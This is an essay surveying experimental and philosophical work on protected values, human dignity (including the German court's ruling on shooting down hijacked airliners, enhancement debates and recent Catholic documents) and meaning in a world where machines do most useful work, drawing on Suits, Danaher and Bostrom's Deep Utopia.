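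People's judgements about whole societies also depend on how much they think and in what order. Kashima and Fernando report that participants became more willing to work for change when they wrote about an ideal society before thinking about their own, rather than after. In nine experiments with 5,776 people, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022, *Population ethical intuitions*) studied how people compare populations by happiness and suffering. Some participants even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world, as long as this raised average happiness. Participants gave more weight to total happiness when the researchers prompted them to reflect. The experiments left out values such as knowledge and beauty, although the researchers thought many people probably care about these as well as welfare.

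### Taboo trade-offs and protected values

People have so far seemed willing to balance reality against pleasure, but there are some values they refuse to balance against anything. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) called these *protected values*. They asked people about acts such as destroying natural forests or using genetic engineering to make people more intelligent. Participants could say that they did not object, that the act was acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or that it was wrong however great the benefits. Baron and Spranca counted anyone who gave the last answer as holding a protected value about that act.

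People with protected values often thought that a small violation was as bad as a large one, which makes sense if they were following a rule against the act rather than adding up its effects. They also tended to become angry at the idea of a trade-off, and often denied that one was necessary. For example, someone might insist that protecting a forest will also help the local economy.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people judge others who consider trading something sacred, such as a life, for money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on an operation to save a boy's life or on other hospital needs. Participants condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him for saving the boy after long thought than for saving him at once, because they regarded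 even considering the alternative as shameful. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they respected him for taking his time. Tetlock calls a choice between two sacred things a tragic trade-off, as opposed to a taboo trade-off, in which only one side is sacred.

Describing a choice differently can move it from one category to the other. A hospital could use a million dollars to save other patients, so someone could have described the administrator's first choice as one life against several. Much of the outrage depends on the word "money". This helps explain why officials rarely say in public that a safety measure costs too much and prefer to talk about protecting more people elsewhere.

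Refusals can also weaken when people think about them. Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) in *How serious are expressions of protected values?* asked participants who had rejected any trade-off to think of cases where the benefits might be great enough. Many then gave up the claim that their value was absolute. Participants also accepted trade-offs when the harm to the protected value was small or unlikely. Someone who says that no benefit could ever justify redesigning human intelligence may not have considered using the same technique to prevent severe brain damage.

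Offering people money to accept a proposal can make them more opposed to it. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Swiss residents whose communities might soon get a nuclear waste site. About 51% said they would accept it, but support fell to about 25% when the interviewers added an offer of yearly compensation. In surveys of Israeli settlers and Palestinians, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) found that adding money to a hypothetical peace deal increased anger and support for violence among people who regarded the issues as sacred. Both fell when the other side instead gave up something sacred of its own, even though this offered no material benefit.

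These results suggest that people who refuse to trade may give way if they see another serious value at stake or if the other side shows respect, but an offer of payment can make them refuse more firmly. Their refusal is usually neither a fixed limit nor an attempt to raise the price. A planner who wants to flood a valley might therefore make more progress with residents by moving the graveyard with proper ceremony than by doubling the compensation.

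### From what people value to what is valuable

Almost all these answers concern situations that the respondents will never face. The philosopher Basil Smith has argued that no survey can put people in the state of mind of someone about to enter an experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, because people who are not frightened can think more clearly about what is good for them. This reply works if the aim is to discover people's considered values, but not if it is to predict what they would do if real machines were on sale and their neighbours had already bought one.

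Many participants were also students or online workers, often from English-speaking countries. For some questions, these narrow samples may matter less than expected. When Smith put a version of De Brigard's reversed case to a more varied group from two countries, 71% stayed in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students, and different wording may explain part of the gap. But a survey of American online workers is a poor basis for deciding what kind of future people in Nigeria or Indonesia want. Today's answers may also change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people may one day accept the machine as virtual reality becomes familiar. A survey could record that change, but not whether people had learned something or merely got used to the technology.

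Even a perfect survey of what people value could not establish what is valuable. Nozick's argument therefore fails as a strict proof, because most people might value reality and be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats it as an argument to the best explanation, which holds that so many people value reality for its own sake because it really is valuable. Experiments can test rival explanations, such as attachment to the status quo and fear of breakdowns. The argument would have collapsed if preferences for reality had disappeared once researchers removed these influences. The preferences shrank, but in some versions of the experiments they remained strong.

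That removes some reasons for dismissing the preference, but others remain. People might have evolved to dislike illusions because deceived animals died young, and they might still dislike illusions that do no harm. Surveys cannot rule this out, since people would give the same answers either way. Wide and firm agreement doesn't show that the preference is sound either. A survey of Europeans in 1600 would probably have found that a large majority thought heresy deserved punishment, and many of them would have refused to tolerate it for any sum.

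## Dignity and whether it can judge a changed humanity

People can be wrong to think something priceless even if they would refuse to trade it for any sum, but Immanuel Kant thought that in one case the refusal is right, whatever anyone feels about it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price, and wit has a price that reflects how much people enjoy it. A thing has dignity if it has no equivalent, and Kant thought this was true only of morality, and of human beings because they are capable of it.

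If a welder leaves, his employer can hire another who is just as good and be no worse off. But someone who kills the welder can't make up for it by bringing another person, or even two, into the world.

Pricelessness alone doesn't forbid much, though. Someone who thinks every life is immensely valuable might conclude that a surgeon should kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Kant's theory blocks this conclusion by adding that we must respect each person and never treat anyone merely as a means. A passenger may use a taxi driver to get home, because the driver has agreed to it for reasons of his own, but the surgeon would be using the visitor as a supply of organs. Dignity as status therefore prohibits some ways of pursuing any goal, even saving lives.

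### Shooting down a hijacked airliner

In January 2003 a man stole a motor glider, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Germany later passed the Aviation Security Act, which allowed the defence minister to have a passenger plane shot down if someone evidently meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them.

The stated objective was to save lives, and an official who considered nothing else would shoot even when an attack was unlikely. In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015), a hijacked airliner with 164 people on board heads for a stadium that holds 70,000. If the crash would kill a tenth of the crowd, a successful attack would kill 7,164 people, including those on board, while shooting the plane down would kill 164. On average, shooting saves lives whenever the chance of an attack is above 164/7,164, or about 2.3%.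 The official would therefore fire even if he were 97% sure that the plane only had a broken radio. The Act required much stronger evidence than that, so its drafters were not just counting lives either.

Six people challenged the law. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the power to shoot down aircraft violated the right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity, where innocent people were on board. In its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the court added that the federal parliament had no authority to pass such a rule. The legal scholar Lepsius saw the central question as whether security concerns may override the life of individuals.

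Dignity was essential to the reasoning because, under the German constitution, laws can limit the right to life but dignity is inviolable. The judges argued that the trapped passengers cannot influence what happens to them. In their view, a state that kills the passengers to save others treats them as objects in its rescue operation and ignores their worth as persons.

The judges also rejected several arguments against this conclusion. The passengers may have only minutes to live, but the constitution protects a life however short it will be. Buying a ticket does not mean consenting to be shot down. Some had argued that the passengers had become part of the weapon, and the judges answered that this view no longer treats them as human beings. However, dignity did not prevent the state from shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, because doing so holds them responsible for their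 own choice to attack.

The main objection is that people on the ground have dignity too, and the ruling leaves them to die along with the passengers. The judges replied that the state must protect the people on the ground, but only in ways the constitution allows. This reply assumes that killing is worse than failing to save, which is plausible in the surgeon's case. But the surgeon needs the visitor's body, whereas the fighter pilot doesn't need the passengers and would fire at the same plane if it were empty. Their deaths are a side effect of stopping the plane, so it is not obvious that he treats them as a means.

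Those who favour shooting could add that nobody knows in advance whether they will be in the plane or the stadium. A rule that permits shooting on very strong evidence would lower everyone's risk of death, so everyone has a reason to accept it. The judges' point about tickets doesn't fully answer this argument, which concerns what people have reason to accept, not what they have agreed to.

When German television broadcast a film of the play in 2016, about 87% of the viewers who voted acquitted the pilot who had shot the airliner down. The voters were self-selected, and they were judging the pilot rather than a law. Someone can excuse a pilot who acts in desperation and still not want a law setting out when ministers may kill innocent citizens.

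### Why altering people might threaten dignity

The passengers already had dignity, and the court asked what the state owed them. Critics of genetic engineering and human enhancement, by contrast, fear that changing people might destroy whatever gives them dignity.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that if we set aside everything accidental about a person, such as looks, class and talent, something essential remains that deserves a minimum of respect. He called it Factor X. It is the way reason, moral choice, emotion and other capacities come together in a human being, rather than any one of them. His two main premises are that equal rights depend on everyone having Factor X and that changing one part of human nature could damage the whole. He needs dignity to mean a status because he is worried about rights.

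If nobody can say exactly what Factor X is, nobody can tell which changes would destroy it. Fukuyama treats this as a reason for caution, and it may be a good one for drastic changes to our emotions. But doubling someone's memory would not obviously remove anything that matters on his account, and people have never needed equal talents to have equal rights. His stronger worry is that people engineered to be superior might decide they were entitled to rule everyone else. Even then, the people they oppressed would still have their dignity, which is why oppressing them would be wrong.

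In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas discussed people whose traits someone else had chosen before they were born. A girl whose parents push her into piano lessons can later argue with them and give up the piano, but if they select her genes for musical talent, she can't undo that choice, even if she objects to it. Habermas thought that people can be moral equals only if each can see herself as the author of her own life, and that a designed person might be unable to do so. He accepted genetic treatment of serious diseases because we can presume that the child would agree to it. He too treats dignity as a status, which he understands as a relation between equals.

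However, nobody chooses her own genes, and a child is no more the author of a talent she got by chance than of one her parents chose. Habermas could reply that the designed child has to live with her parents' intentions, but so do plenty of children with ordinary genes. His argument is strongest when a design closes off possibilities, as it would if engineers made people who could enjoy only factory work. It is weaker when parents choose a better memory for their child, since that is useful in almost any life, and it doesn't apply to adults who choose to alter themselves.

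*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, raised another concern. The physician Leon Kass, then the council's chairman, argued that a person who improves through her own efforts has some understanding of how those efforts change her. A runner feels the connection between training and getting faster, but she doesn't experience a drug's effects as her own doing. If excellence is admirable partly because it is the person's own, drugs may produce better results that deserve less admiration. This argument concerns dignity as a quality, so an enhanced runner may have less to be proud of even though nobody has violated her rights.

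The argument has some force in sport, where the point is to see what people can do under certain limits. It has less force in a hospital, where most patients would want the surgeon with the steadiest hands, even if those hands were steady because of a pill. Many drugs also help people make an effort rather than replace it.

Kass also made a much larger prediction, which Bostrom quotes. If humanity mastered its own nature, Kass wrote, the inevitable results would include mediocrity, drug-induced contentment and "souls without loves and longings", and man would become "a contented cow". Bostrom points out that Kass offers no tested theory or data to show that this is inevitable. We can imagine futures in which Kass is right and others in which the opposite happens.

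### Whether dignity adds anything to autonomy

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin thought such debates would be clearer without the word "dignity". In *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, she argued that in medical ethics dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. When patients ask for "death with dignity", for example, they usually want the right to refuse treatment. Some had said that medical students violate the dignity of the newly dead by practising procedures on their bodies. Macklin replied that a corpse has no autonomy to respect, and that the real issues are what the person wanted and how the relatives feel.

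This works well for patients who can make choices, but less well for the father in the care home whose assistant chats over his head while feeding him. If he has severe dementia, she may not be overriding any choice he can make, but she is still treating him badly. The political philosopher Michael Rosen, in *Dignity* (2012), distinguishes the worth a person has from treatment that expresses respect for that worth. Someone can treat a person disrespectfully without restricting his choices. Rosen also thinks we have a duty to treat dead bodies with dignity, even when nobody benefits.

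Macklin could answer that "respect for persons" covers the father as well. But then the phrase means more than respecting his choices, and we still need to know what it requires. The dispute is partly about which term to use for the same thing.

Dignity and autonomy sometimes conflict. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, near Paris, banned a nightclub show in which customers threw Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism. Wackenheim wore protective clothing and had agreed to be thrown for pay. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995 on grounds of human dignity. Wackenheim objected that the ban had put him out of work, and that for him dignity meant having a job. The case is evidence that "dignity" can mean something other than autonomy, but it also shows why Macklin's readers might prefer autonomy.

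The psychologist Steven Pinker made a broader attack in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), his review of the Council's essay collection. He argued that dignity is relative, because ideas of it vary with time and place, and fungible, because people readily trade it for other things. For example, they put up with security searches and colonoscopies for the sake of safety and health. He also argued that dignity can be harmful, because dictators are fond of it and governments have often repressed people in its name. Pinker accepted that dignity has some importance, because people who appear degraded are easier to mistreat.

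His examples of trading dignity mostly concern dignity as a quality. A man having a colonoscopy gives up some composure but keeps his full status. If the doctor called in colleagues to laugh at him, she would wrong him even though he had consented to the examination.

In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a reply to the charge that dignity is relative. He argues that the modern idea of dignity gives everyone a high rank that once belonged to a few. Many societies that flogged peasants would have thought it outrageous to flog a duke, and now nobody may be treated in ways once unthinkable for a duke. On this view, it is unsurprising that signs of respect vary. Taking off one's hat is polite in one place and meaningless in another, but in both places people can tell whether someone is treating them as inferior.

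On Waldron's account, dignity also adds something to autonomy, because others must answer to a person of rank and hear her out whether or not they are interfering with her choices. Pinker is still right that officials can abuse the idea, as they can abuse liberty or equality. But Wackenheim could use Waldron's account against the mayor. A duke could usually decide for himself what was beneath him, so if everyone now has a duke's rank, an official needs a very good reason to protect a man's dignity against his wishes.

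### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Nick Bostrom accepts that dignity matters but denies that it counts against enhancement in general. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues that posthumans, beings whose capacities greatly exceed those of present humans, could also have dignity as status. Kant's theory supports this view, because if dignity comes from the capacity for reason and moral agency, it is not restricted to our species, and beings who reasoned better than we do would easily qualify. Societies have already extended full moral status to women, slaves and men without property, so Bostrom thinks they could extend it to posthumans too.

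In his 2008 essay, Bostrom discusses dignity as a quality and argues that enhancement could increase it. Better self-control and concentration would help people stay composed. A great increase in compassion might have the opposite effect, because the suffering in the world would upset them more, though someone with a firm sense of purpose could turn the compassion into action. Bostrom also asks how much dignity there is in watching television for four or five hours a day and never having an original idea, and he suspects that people's dignity has more room to rise than to fall.

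The motive for an enhancement also matters. There is something undignified about someone taking a drug to sharpen her thinking because of a slick advertisement, even if the drug then makes her better at resisting advertisements. Refusing a useful drug out of laziness or prejudice would be similarly undignified. Bostrom sees the main danger in drugs that adjust people to whatever situation they are in. People could use them to get rid of their ideals and their ability to rebel, as the characters do with soma in *Brave New World*.

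His most original suggestion concerns a far future in which technology has removed most limits. People can change their bodies and moods at will, and can make a redwood forest vanish and rebuild an exact copy elsewhere. Bostrom distinguishes loud values, such as relieving suffering, from quiet ones, such as the dignity of an old tree. Today a loud value nearly always outweighs a quiet one, and it should, because vaccinating a poor child matters more than a tree. But a world that always ignored quiet values would become sterile. In the imagined future, people have largely satisfied the loud values and can attend to the quiet ones. They show dignity by choosing to leave the forest alone when nothing forces them to.

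This is a good answer to Kass, who was also talking about dignity as a quality. It rebuts the claim that enhancement must degrade people, but it gives no reason to expect most people to use the technology as Bostrom hopes. Advertising is more common than quiet devotion to redwoods, which is some reason to doubt that they would.

It doesn't answer Fukuyama, who worried about equal rights. The 2005 argument does address him, but it shows only that enhanced and unenhanced people could all have dignity as status, not that the enhanced would respect everyone else's. When Bostrom considers whether ordinary humans would lose dignity by becoming the second most advanced species, he replies that losing rank is different from losing dignity. That is true, but Fukuyama could say that people who lose rank often lose their rights too.

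Habermas's position is affected least, because Bostrom's own test gives an enhancement dignity when the enhanced person has endorsed it as part of her own ideal, and an embryo can't endorse anything. The person it becomes might endorse the enhancement later, but that depends on whether her designers left her able to refuse it.

Bostrom also weakens his own forecast. He writes that if we could see society a few centuries from now, it would probably look undignified to us even without enhancement, because each age finds other ages lacking. He concludes that dignity, when applied to whole societies, is too indeterminate for confident predictions. This is a reason to distrust both our disgust at a posthuman society and our admiration for one.

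### What the Catholic statements add

Bostrom notes in a footnote that if dignity depends on the capacity for reason, as Kant held, small children and people with severe intellectual disabilities may not have it. The Catholic Church has tried to solve this problem. Its *Declaration “Dignitas Infinita” on Human Dignity* (2024), issued by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, attributes infinite dignity to every human being in every circumstance. On this view, other people don't grant dignity on the basis of someone's gifts or qualities, so they can't withdraw it.

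The declaration distinguishes this "ontological" dignity from three other kinds. People lose moral dignity when they do evil, lack social dignity when they live in extreme poverty, and lack existential dignity when they experience their lives as unworthy, perhaps because of illness or addiction. These distinctions explain how someone can live in undignified conditions without being worth any less. They also clarify Fukuyama's argument, because if nobody can lose ontological dignity, engineering can violate it but can't remove it.

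According to the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, people can recognise this dignity by reason alone, without religious belief. Its declaration takes up an old definition of a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature". On this definition, an unconscious man has full dignity because he is still a being of a rational kind, even though he can't reason. The argument covers everyone, but it works only if a being's kind determines its worth even when the being lacks the capacities that make the kind special. Many philosophers deny this. The declaration's other ground, that God creates and loves each person, avoids this problem but requires belief in God.

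Even those who agree that dignity is infinite can disagree about what violates it. Tornielli (2024), in *New Vatican document lists ‘grave violations’ of human dignity*, reports that the document lists war, poverty and violence against women, but also abortion, surrogacy, euthanasia and gender theory. Supporters of assisted dying appeal to dignity too. Each conclusion therefore needs its own argument, for example about when a human life begins or whether a person may choose to end their own life.

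The later statements address technology. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial intelligence, warns against judging people by the work they can do. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), from the International Theological Commission, a group of Catholic theologians, deals directly with plans to alter humanity. It defines transhumanism as the belief that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and even death, and posthumanism as doubt about whether any human form is worth preserving. It calls the transhumanist hope of immortality naive and arrogant, and describes posthumanism as an escape that begins by devaluing human beings.

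The International Theological Commission's central premise is that being a person is a gift, not something we have made or acquired. But people may improve a gift, and the Commission says that nobody should simply resign herself to every human limitation. The 2024 declaration likewise allows people to develop and enhance their abilities. So anyone who condemns redesign but approves of medicine and education also needs to know what human nature is for. The Commission acknowledges that every idea of development assumes some ideal by which to tell progress from decline, and its own ideal is communion with God and with other people. The same point applies to transhumanists, since anyone who calls a longer life an improvement is also relying on an ideal.

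In 1486 the Renaissance humanist philosopher Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that, unlike other creatures, he could shape himself into whatever he preferred. Bostrom cites this as a precedent for finding dignity in self-transformation. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the striving humanism of Silicon Valley with the Church's humanism, which values people as finite beings.

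The essay was prompted by *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's letter on protecting the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier Pope Leo's letter on industrial labour, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In the new letter, the Pope denies that AI systems have experiences or a conscience. The economist Michael Strain, a Catholic, agrees, but concedes in *AI's promise must not come at the cost of human dignity* (2026) that accepting the Pope's view depends partly on what one already believes about consciousness and being human.

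Two pieces in a Jesuit magazine depend on these beliefs. *Dignity vs. consciousness* (Sullivan, 2026) relies on the claim that minds grasp truth, goodness and beauty as objective features of reality. *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (America Magazine, 2026) traces dignity to God's action, which gives humans an origin and a destination that no machine shares. Someone who rejects both premises may still accept the Pope's practical demands, such as care for the vulnerable, but will need other reasons to think that only humans can have dignity.

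### A kind and competent authority

In the managed society from the beginning of this discussion, administrators run everything for the people's own good. In a 1793 essay, Kant called a government that treats its subjects as children, unable to tell what is good for them, the greatest despotism imaginable. He thought each person was entitled to seek happiness in his own way. This objection applies even though the administrators don't use anyone for someone else's benefit, and so might seem not to violate a ban on treating people merely as means. Kant also denied the vote to women and servants, so he was objecting to managing people's happiness, not to ruling them without their votes.

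Others have directly connected dignity to political participation. In a 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the German court held that citizens' right to an equal say over public power is anchored in human dignity. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith quotes Pope John Paul II, who counted it a violation of dignity when people cannot exercise their right of participation. Waldron's account suggests that participation matters to dignity because administrators who never have to listen to adults about their own affairs give them the rank of children, however well they look after them.

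Macklin can condemn the managed society without mentioning dignity, because it overrides people's autonomy. But if everyone freely votes to hand over power forever, their autonomy seems to count in favour of the arrangement, though their grandchildren never agreed to it. Kant thought that people must not sell themselves into slavery, and a Kantian might say the same about this vote. The claim that the voters wronged themselves needs something like Kant's view. People who think the voters were entitled to choose will probably side with Wackenheim too.

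Pinker would presumably ask who is worse off. Nobody is worse off in health, income or happiness, but the dispute is over whether those measures leave something out. Fukuyama's argument about altering human nature doesn't apply, since everyone's biology is the same as before. For Kass and Bostrom, the issue is what sort of people the arrangement produces. If people become passive, they lose some dignity as a quality. However, Bostrom regards this kind of dignity as one virtue among many, so he could accept the loss if the administrators offered enough in return, such as five more years of life.

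The case gets harder if the administrators also alter embryos so that no one will ever want to govern. Habermas can say that this wrongs the people born from them, because it settles before birth a question that each should be able to answer for herself. If the next generation can still understand self-government but doesn't care for it, the administrators still owe them a say and would have to grant it if they asked.

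But suppose the alteration goes further and leaves people unable to think about how they are governed. They may be affectionate, healthy and good at their work. Nobody wrongs a small child by not letting her vote, and it is hard to see how the administrators wrong these people by deciding for them. On the Catholic view, they still have infinite dignity, which forbids anyone to abuse or humiliate them, but it doesn't give them a use for a vote. Dignity as status therefore gives us grounds to condemn those who made the change, but not the lives people lead afterwards. Someone who thinks those lives are worse than ours has to say what is missing from them, whether an excellence of character or something worth caring about.

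## Meaning in a world where little needs doing

People who can no longer think about how they are governed can still care about their children, their gardens and their friends, so their lives may contain plenty of meaning. In another kind of future, people keep all their faculties but have nothing useful left to do, because machines grow the food, treat the sick and teach the children better than people could. Whether their lives would be meaningful depends on what makes any life meaningful, which philosophers have explained in three main ways.

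### What makes a life meaningful

On subjective accounts, a life is meaningful if the person living it cares about what she is doing. In *Good and Evil* (1970), the philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the Greek gods took pity on Sisyphus, whom they had condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, and gave him an intense desire to roll stones. The stone still rolls back down, but Sisyphus now spends eternity doing what he most wants to do. Taylor thought all meaning comes from within in this way.

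Taylor's view implies that automation is no great threat, but it makes meaning suspiciously easy to get. A midwife whose work machines have taken over would need only to find something else that absorbs her, and if nothing did, a drug might help. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer has rewired his mind to delight in carving chair legs, and he has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Chace reports that Nick Bostrom uses Peer to distinguish boredom, a feeling that technology could abolish, from boringness, which is a property of the life itself. Peer's life is very boring in this second sense, however much he enjoys it.

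Objective accounts hold that some things are worth doing whatever anyone feels about them, and that a meaningful life is suitably connected to those things. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory is one of the best known of this type. According to Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, it requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines do everything useful, people no longer produce value, and on this theory their lives lose an important part of their meaning. An objective account could instead require only that people understand important truths or love what is good, which they could still do.

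Objective accounts of meaning have the opposite weakness. If a doctor saves hundreds of lives but finds every day of her work empty, it seems odd to tell her that her life is full of meaning.

Susan Wolf combines the two in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", that is, when a person loves something worth loving and actively engages with it. The contented Sisyphus's life lacks meaning because rolling stones is worthless, and the doctor's does because she doesn't love her work. In an automated world there would still be plenty worth loving, such as music, mountains and other people. It is less clear how far people could still actively engage with what they love, which for Wolf includes creating, protecting, promoting and honouring it. Machines could protect a forest better than its human admirers,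 but they couldn't honour it on the admirers' behalf. Automation therefore takes away some meaning on Wolf's view, though less than on Metz's. How much it takes away depends on what is objectively worthwhile, and Wolf admits she has no theory of that.

### The argument from achievement

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. He retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the number one, he would no longer be at the top. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm take his despair as a warning about what automation could do to work. In its simplest form, the argument has four steps:

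1. A meaningful life needs achievements.
2. To achieve something, a person's effort must make a difference to a worthwhile result.
3. If machines do every useful task better than people, human effort makes no difference to such results.
4. So people in that world achieve nothing, and their lives lack meaning.

Danaher and Nyholm defend a more cautious version, in which a life without achievement is poorer but achievement is not the only source of meaning. They also treat achievement as a matter of degree. An achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if the person caused it by more than luck, if it took her more effort or time, and, usually, if she freely chose to pursue it. Winning the lottery, for example, is not an achievement, because the winner became rich by luck.

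Automation can weaken all of these except perhaps the last. A worker who used to make cars and now maintains the robots that make them contributes less directly to the valuable result. A warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route may walk as far as before, but no longer has to work out the best one. Even the people in charge can lose something. AlphaGo's programmers built the system but did not think of the moves that beat Lee. Danaher and Nyholm call such losses "achievement gaps".

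The first step of the simple argument is too strong. The man who nursed his dying wife for a year did not save her, and a professional might have nursed her better, but hardly anyone would call his year meaningless.

The third step is ambiguous because "making a difference" can mean that the result would not have happened otherwise, or just that the person brought it about. If two surgeons are on duty and one of them removes a burst appendix, she has saved the patient even though her colleague would have done it equally well. So the existence of better machines doesn't stop people achieving things unless the machines do the work instead.

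People could then keep some work for themselves, but this is hardest to justify where the work matters most. If a robot surgeon lost one patient in 10,000 and a human surgeon lost one in 1,000, a human surgeon who insisted on operating would be risking other people's lives for her own achievement. If the robot were only faster, she would harm nobody, but Danaher and Nyholm point out that people don't earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. The achievements most likely to survive are therefore ones where little depends on the result, or where it matters that a person does the work.

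Automation can also make new achievements possible. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) compared professional Go players' moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that their decisions became better and more original after programs surpassed human players. Lee's successors could no longer be the best players in the world, but they could still play better than any person had before. This is more encouraging for Go, where people want to watch other people play, than for surgery, where patients mostly want to get well.

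Danaher and Nyholm suggest some remedies at work. People could carve individual decorations on machine-made furniture, for example, or take more pride in what a team achieves. But they suspect that the ultimate solution may be to find achievement outside work.

### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people in utopia would spend their time playing games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts a rule against carrying it there, because the rule makes golf possible.

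In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagined a utopia where people can have any object at once and already know everything. One of them, John Striver, wants to build a house. He could have one instantly, so using a hammer is an unnecessary obstacle that he has chosen, which makes his carpentry a game. A scientist who works out an answer she could have looked up is also playing a game. Suits concluded that everything left to do in utopia would be a game. Liam Mitchell calls this conclusion quixotic in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*.

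The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *Games and the Good* (2006) that achieving something difficult is good in itself, even if the goal is trivial. If so, a life in which little needs doing might still be worthwhile. A mountaineer who reaches a summit has planned well, used many skills and endured a great deal, and the value of this doesn't depend on anyone needing her to reach it. But Hurka also thinks it is better to do something equally difficult that brings about a great good, so a life of games would lack part of the value that achievement can have.

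Danaher worries about the loss of achievement at work, but he welcomes the exchange. His book *Automation and utopia* describes work as a source of misery for most people and proposes a future of games and virtual worlds, in which people could flourish more fully than they do now. His chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* starts from the *hikikomori*, Japanese people who withdraw from society and may stay in their rooms for years. He sees them as a symptom of the burdens of modern work and, more controversially, as a possible solution. They are an awkward example, since many seem to have retreated from life in distress rather than chosen something better. But they live among people who expect them to get a job, and nobody would expect that in Danaher's utopia.

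The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that Suits's utopia is not intelligible. On the reconstruction in Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a utopia can motivate us only if we have a clear sense of how to get there, and Suits doesn't provide one. This counts against adopting Suits's utopia as a political goal, but it doesn't show that the people in it would have meaningless lives.

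Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, which discusses Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, raises a more practical doubt. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she will lift in two years, weightlifting might stop being much of a sport. The gold medal would go to whichever of the few people with ideal genes missed the fewest training sessions. Knowing in advance who will win might ruin a game in a way that superior machines don't, given that chess has survived the arrival of unbeatable programs.

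Games also lack something that even dull work can provide, a reason to get up that doesn't depend on being in the mood. If a night nurse stays at home, someone may go without painkillers, whereas abandoning a jigsaw puzzle lets nobody down. Suits took this problem seriously. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people learn that everything they do is a game and conclude that their lives are hardly worth living. They start pretending that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that solved scientific problems still need solving.

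### Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left for people in a "solved world", where technology is as advanced as it can be and society uses it well. He distinguishes two ways people could become redundant.

In shallow redundancy, machines do every paid job better and more cheaply than people can, but people still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn a language, so they have plenty of reasons to do things. Bostrom thinks a society could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, with schools that prepare children for friendship, sport and art instead of employment.

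In deep redundancy, unpaid activities lose their practical purpose too. Tiny robots could condition people's muscles while they sleep, and machines could edit a language straight into their brains. A gardener in a shallowly redundant society still has to dig to get the garden she imagines, but in a deeply redundant one she could have it without digging. Bostrom calls this second condition "post-instrumental" because nobody needs to do anything as a means to something else. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He suggests that our lives might lose their shape without the need to pay rent and brush our teeth.

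According to The Independent, he calls the layers of his answer "five rings of defence". The first two are pleasure and rich experience, such as awe at great art or a deep truth. The third is activities that people do for their own sake, and the fourth is artificial purposes, which are goals people set themselves in order to have something to pursue. If someone can reach the top of Everest in an instant, she has to make climbing on foot part of her goal. This applies Suits's idea of a game to life in general, and it has the same shortcoming.

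The fifth ring is meant to provide purposes that people don't just invent for themselves, through ties to other people and to shared traditions. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to do something herself. Anna then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. Astral Codex Ten criticizes this as gimmicky, because Ben could pledge to be unhappy unless Anna climbs Everest. But there are more natural cases in ordinary life. A bride who asks an old friend to give a speech would be disappointed if a machine had written it, even if it was funny. A robot can't fast on a believer's behalf, and a woman who hoped her grandchildren would remember her wanted them to do it themselves, not program a computer to do it.

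This answers the argument from achievement better than games do, because it identifies things that people can't hand over without losing the point of them. Self-government may be another. Citizens can have a machine wash their clothes for them, but they would not be governing themselves if a machine chose their laws. Astral Codex Ten suggests politics as a further source of meaning and notes that Bostrom barely discusses it. Even a solved world would have open questions, such as whether to allow mountains where no machine will rescue a climber, even if she falls and changes her mind about wanting help.

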